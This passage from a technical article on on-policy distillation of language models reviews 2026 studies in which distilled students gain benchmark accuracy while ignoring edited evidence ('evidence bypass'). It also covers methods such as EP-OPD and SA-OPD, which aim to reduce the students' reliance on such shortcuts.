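This β is a separate setting for which level of surprise gets full weight. If β is 1, a continuation with a surprise of 1 has a weight of 1, and one with a surprise of 4 has a weight of 0.20. The reasoning is that a very predictable continuation teaches little and a very surprising one probably relies on the hidden solution. The researchers had 15,043 continuations labelled without reference to these scores, and 91% of those with a surprise of at least 4 were labelled as leakage.

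Adding this weighting to OPSD raised the share of problems solved on the three competitions from 62.2% to 67.8%. But the protection may weaken during training, because once a student starts to learn a phrase such as "the given solution", the phrase becomes less surprising and its weight rises.

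## Testing distillation by changing the document or removing the prompt

Accuracy alone can't show whether a student found an answer in the given material or already favoured it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested this with questions about scientific papers in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026). They edited each paper to support a different answer, then asked the same question. After on-policy distillation, students answered more questions correctly from the original papers, but they also kept the old answer more often when the paper had changed. Xu and colleagues call this evidence bypass. As in Kehelella and Dutta's tests with edited passages, the shortcut is an answer the student already prefers.

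### Matched documents

The questions came from QASPER, which has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing, and PeerQA, which has 579 questions from peer reviews of 208 papers. Both datasets mark the passages that support each answer. The main tests used questions with short answers that a program could check, such as a name, a number or the direction of an effect.

Suppose a paper says that removing one component of a system lowers its F1 score by 4.2 points. The edit changes the drop to 0.4 points, updates any sentence that depends on the number, and leaves the rest of the paper unchanged. Automatic checks and human reviewers then confirmed that each edited test paper supported only the new answer.

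Xu and colleagues also made three control versions of each paper. The first rewords the decisive passage without changing its meaning, and the second adds irrelevant paragraphs from a different paper, so the answer should stay the same for both. The third deletes the evidence, so the correct answer becomes that the paper doesn't contain enough information. A student that does badly on every version is probably sensitive to edits in general, while one that does badly only when the evidence changes or disappears is probably not using the evidence.

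Bypass counts only questions that the student answers correctly from the original paper:

$$\text{bypass}=\Pr(\text{old answer from edited paper}\mid\text{correct answer from original paper})$$

If a student answers 50 of 100 questions correctly from the original papers and repeats 10 of those answers after the edits, its bypass rate is 20%. A student can also drop the old answer without finding the new one, so the researchers measured accuracy on the edited papers separately.

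### Higher accuracy, weaker use of evidence

The main student was a pretrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion. Both saw the same paper. The table compares on-policy distillation, using the reverse KL, with two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning.

| QASPER | Accuracy, original papers | Accuracy, edited papers | Bypass | Correct refusals, evidence deleted |
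|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% |

Distillation raised accuracy on the original papers by 3.4 points and lowered it on the edited ones by 5.3 points. These changes differ by 8.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 12.4).

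The two bypass rates cover different sets of questions, because each includes only the questions that the model first answered correctly. Multiplying each rate by the model's accuracy on the original papers converts it to a share of all questions. The student gave the right answer and then wrongly kept it on 9.8% of all questions before training (0.490 × 0.201) and on 18.8% after distillation (0.524 × 0.358).

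The controls suggest that editing in general was not the cause. Accuracy on reworded papers rose from 48.7% to 51.9%, almost as much as on the originals, and most of the gain also remained in the test with irrelevant paragraphs. The student's explanations also got worse. Experts who didn't know which model had written them found evidence errors in 28.5% of reasoning steps before distillation and 38.3% after.

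The effect was largest on questions where the student already favoured the original answer. Xu and colleagues measured this preference by giving the untrained student each question without the paper, then divided the questions into four equal groups.

| Bypass, by prior preference for the old answer | Weakest quarter | Second | Third | Strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 16% | 21% | 29% |
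| On-policy distillation | 17% | 24% | 34% | 49% |
| Increase | 5 points | 8 points | 13 points | 20 points |

In the strongest quarter, the distilled student repeated almost half of its correct answers after the paper no longer supported them. This fits the idea that distillation strengthens answers the student already prefers, but it doesn't establish the cause, since questions with familiar answers may differ in other ways.

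A smaller student, with 1.7 billion parameters, also gained accuracy on original papers and lost accuracy on edited ones. Both students showed the same pattern on PeerQA. The losses on edited papers ranged from 2.6 to 5.3 points.

### Why one document per question is not enough

Xu and colleagues prove that if each question appears with only one document, a student can fit the training data equally well by reading the document or by remembering the answer. For any student that reads the documents and answers correctly, there is another that ignores them and gives the same output for each training question. Both have the same loss, so minimizing it doesn't favor the student that reads, just as it didn't favor shape over position for the stars and moons.

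A simple model from the paper shows how much the edited documents can reveal. Let u be the strength of the student's preference for the old answer before reading, and v the strength of the document's influence. The probability of the old answer is

$$\text{original paper: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+v)}},\qquad \text{edited paper: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u-v)}}$$

A student with u = 0 and v = 3 relies only on the document. It gives the old answer 95.3% of the time with the original document and 4.7% of the time with the edited one. A student with u = 2 and v = 1 relies mostly on memory. It also gives the old answer 95.3% of the time with the original document, but still gives it 73.1% of the time after the edit. Testing with original documents can't distinguish the two students because it measures only the sum of u and v, which is 3 for both.

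Training on both papers distinguishes these students. A student that ignores the document has an average loss of at least ln 2, as does the one guessing the hidden coin, but here a student can lower its loss by reading the document.

The proof shows only that the data allow both kinds of student, not which kind training will produce. The teacher's signal may still favour one of them.

### Evidence-Paired On-Policy Distillation

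Evidence-Paired On-Policy Distillation (EP-OPD) trains the student on both versions of each paper. The student writes a separate answer to each, and the teacher scores each answer with the matching paper in view. A second loss makes the student prefer the answer that each paper supports:

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}\max\big(0,\;m-s(a_b\mid D_b)+s(a_{1-b}\mid D_b)\big)$$

D₀ and D₁ are the two papers, a₀ and a₁ are the answers they support, s is an answer's average log-probability per token, and the margin m is 0.2. Suppose that, with the edited paper, the student gives the new answer, "0.4 points", a score of −1.2 and the old answer, "4.2 points", a score of −0.9. The penalty for this paper is 0.2 + 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.5. It falls to zero once the new answer scores at least 0.2 higher than the old one.

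The table compares EP-OPD with its parts and with other changes to standard distillation.

| Training on QASPER | Original papers | Edited papers | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Standard distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation on both papers, without the pair loss | 52.1% | 38.5% | 27.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the answers to both papers | 50.5% | 42.0% | 25.3% |
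| EP-OPD | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Standard distillation, forward KL at temperature 2 | 48.9% | 45.7% | 24.5% |
| Standard distillation, teacher told which paragraphs matter | 57.3% | 47.8% | 22.8% |
| Standard distillation, teacher shown the decisive passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% |

EP-OPD kept 85% of standard distillation's gain on original papers and recovered 66% of its loss on edited ones. But the student was still less accurate on edited papers than before any distillation, showed more bypass, and refused less often when the evidence was missing. Across both datasets and both student sizes, EP-OPD recovered between 54% and 66% of the loss.

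Adding the edited papers without the pair loss cut bypass by 8.6 points but did not improve accuracy on those papers. The student gave its old answers less often but did not give the new correct answers more often. Adding the pair loss then raised accuracy on edited papers by 4.2 points, so the accuracy gain depended on telling the student which answer each paper supported.

Paired training does less well against simple fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on answers to the original papers alone gave 43.8% accuracy on edited papers and 23.7% bypass, both better than EP-OPD and fine-tuning on the answers to both papers. The differences are only one or two points, but they go against the theory, which predicts that pairs help. EP-OPD's advantage over fine-tuning on the original papers is higher accuracy on those papers, 51.9% compared with 50.2%.

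### Showing the teacher the decisive passage

Showing the teacher the decisive passage was the only method in the table that improved all three measures over the untrained student. It used no edited papers in training, which confirms that a student can learn to use evidence when trained on one document per question, if the teacher's signal is good enough.

The marking was privileged information, but the marked passage, unlike a worked solution, is also in the paper given to the student, so the student can learn to find it. The marking likely also raises the probability that the teacher assigns to reasoning that uses the right part of the paper.

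Showing the teacher the decisive passage requires someone to mark it for every training question, so Xu and colleagues treat this method as a test of what ideal information could achieve. But EP-OPD also needs marked passages to create its edits, as well as a second version of the paper and its answer. Where the passages are already marked, showing them to the teacher is simpler and worked much better, although the researchers tested this only with the larger student on QASPER.

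The instructions in these tests required the student to use only the supplied paper, so keeping the old answer was an error. Without that requirement, a student that had learned the correct figure would have good reason not to use a misprinted one, since documents, like users, can be wrong.

### Removing the prompt

Editing documents takes a lot of work, so other researchers have looked for signs of a shortcut in the teacher's signal. *When Teachers Mislead* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Spurious-Signal-Aware On-Policy Distillation (SA-OPD). A teacher may favor some words whatever the question. If its predictions differ from the student's just as much when the question is removed from both prompts, the difference probably comes from that bias.

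For each token y_t that the student writes, SA-OPD calculates the difference between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities:

$$A_t=\log\pi_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

It then removes the prompt x, including any image, and repeats the calculation with the same text so far. The size of the change is

$$\Delta_t=\left|A_t^{\text{with prompt}}-A_t^{\text{without prompt}}\right|$$

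With its initial settings, SA-OPD drops a token from training if its change (Δ) is among the smallest 20% and its disagreement (the absolute value of A) is among the largest 30%. If the two measures were unrelated, this would remove 6% of all tokens.

Suppose a student is describing a chart and writes that it "clearly" shows something. With the chart and question in view, the student gives "clearly" a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.05. Without them, the student gives it 0.55 and the teacher still gives it 0.05:

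$$A^{\text{with}}=\ln\frac{0.60}{0.05}\approx2.48,\qquad A^{\text{without}}=\ln\frac{0.55}{0.05}\approx2.40,\qquad \Delta\approx0.09$$

The disagreement is large and barely depends on the chart, so the filter drops the token. The student might instead misread a number, with the same probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05. If both models give that number a probability of 0.10 without the chart, A falls from 2.48 to zero, so the filter keeps the token and the student can learn from the correction.

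For the visual tasks, Jiang and colleagues distilled a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model into a 2-billion-parameter one. For mathematics, they distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one. TIP, the best competing method on average, selects tokens by how uncertain the student is and how much it disagrees with the teacher.

| Average benchmark score | Standard distillation | TIP | SA-OPD |
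|---|---|---|---|
| Visual understanding | 50.5 | 52.3 | 54.0 |
| Visual reasoning | 60.4 | 61.6 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 28.5 | 29.3 | 30.4 |

The extra calculations lengthened training by 3% to 8%. Most of the gain in visual understanding came from CountQA, a test of counting objects in photographs, where the score rose from 26.4 to 33.6. For these tasks, SA-OPD also limits how much of the total signal the filter may remove. The 33.6 may be somewhat inflated because it is the best score from several settings of that limit. Without the limit, the score was 30.8, the same as that of another competing method.

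Both parts of the filter contributed. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, standard distillation scored 67.2 and SA-OPD scored 72.2. Dropping a similar number of tokens at random gave 67.6, and dropping them only for a small Δ gave 69.0. Dropping them only for large disagreement gave 69.8, so about half of the gain required no information about the prompt.

### What the filter can miss

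The text so far can contain everything needed to judge the next token. Suppose a student writes "3 × 4 = 13", giving "13" a probability of 0.50. A good teacher would give "13" a much lower probability, say 0.01, with or without the original problem in its prompt. A is then 3.91 in both cases, so Δ is zero, and the filter may remove a useful correction.

Jiang and colleagues examined the tokens that SA-OPD filtered out in 500 visual-understanding examples. Content words made up 69.9% of them, and most of those words had already appeared in the text. Stock reasoning words made up only 1.5%. A repeated word is easy to predict without the image, but the teacher may still be correct to assign it a low probability, so filtering it out may discard a useful correction.

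The filter also can't detect a shortcut inside the prompt. If a teacher recognises a cow by the grass in a photograph, removing the photograph changes its prediction, so the signal appears to depend properly on the input. The same happens if the teacher relies on a user's mistaken opinion in the prompt. SA-OPD can weaken general language habits, but it doesn't separate the causal part of an input from the rest.

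A related method, *VC-OPD* (Feng, 2026), has the same limitation. It compares the teacher's predictions for an original image and a damaged copy, then gives more weight to tokens whose probability depends on the image. With a 3-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, this raised average accuracy from 46.6% to 48.9%. Feng acknowledges that a token can matter to the reasoning without depending on the image, so the method may give too little weight to words that organise an argument.

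### Benchmark gains and shortcut reliance

SA-OPD's improvements do not establish that its students rely less on shortcuts, because all its reported scores come from ordinary benchmarks with no edited images or questions. Xu and colleagues found that distillation can raise ordinary accuracy while making a student less responsive to evidence, so higher scores could accompany either more or less reliance on shortcuts.

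Tests with images gave similar results. In *STAR*, Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 6,176 pairs of images that differ only in the detail that determines the answer. When they hid that detail, three Qwen3.5 models kept 54% to 59% of their accuracy, though some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses from the options. In a stricter test, the researchers used only pairs where a model answered correctly from the original image and from each version's decisive detail shown alone. The models still gave the original image's answer for 10.6% to 12.2% of the edited images.

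A student model can have a low distillation loss, as well as a high benchmark score, and still give the old answer when the image changes. Zou and colleagues looked at the fifth of correct answers on which teacher and student agreed most closely. When shown edited versions of the corresponding images, the models gave the old answer 17% to 22% of the time.

Zou and colleagues also trained students on both images in each pair. This raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 points over training on the originals alone, depending on the other parts of the method. Because these differences are so small, a benchmark average is a poor way to detect whether a student has started using the decisive detail.

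The papers on evidence bypass and SA-OPD are both from the second half of 2026, and other groups need to repeat their experiments. Xu and colleagues used only Qwen3 models. Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, along with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3, so behaviors shared by this family could affect both sets of results. Feng reports gains with InternVL3.5 as well, but again on ordinary benchmarks. A more direct test of SA-OPD would be to train students with and without the filter, then compare their bypass rates on Xu and colleagues' edited papers.
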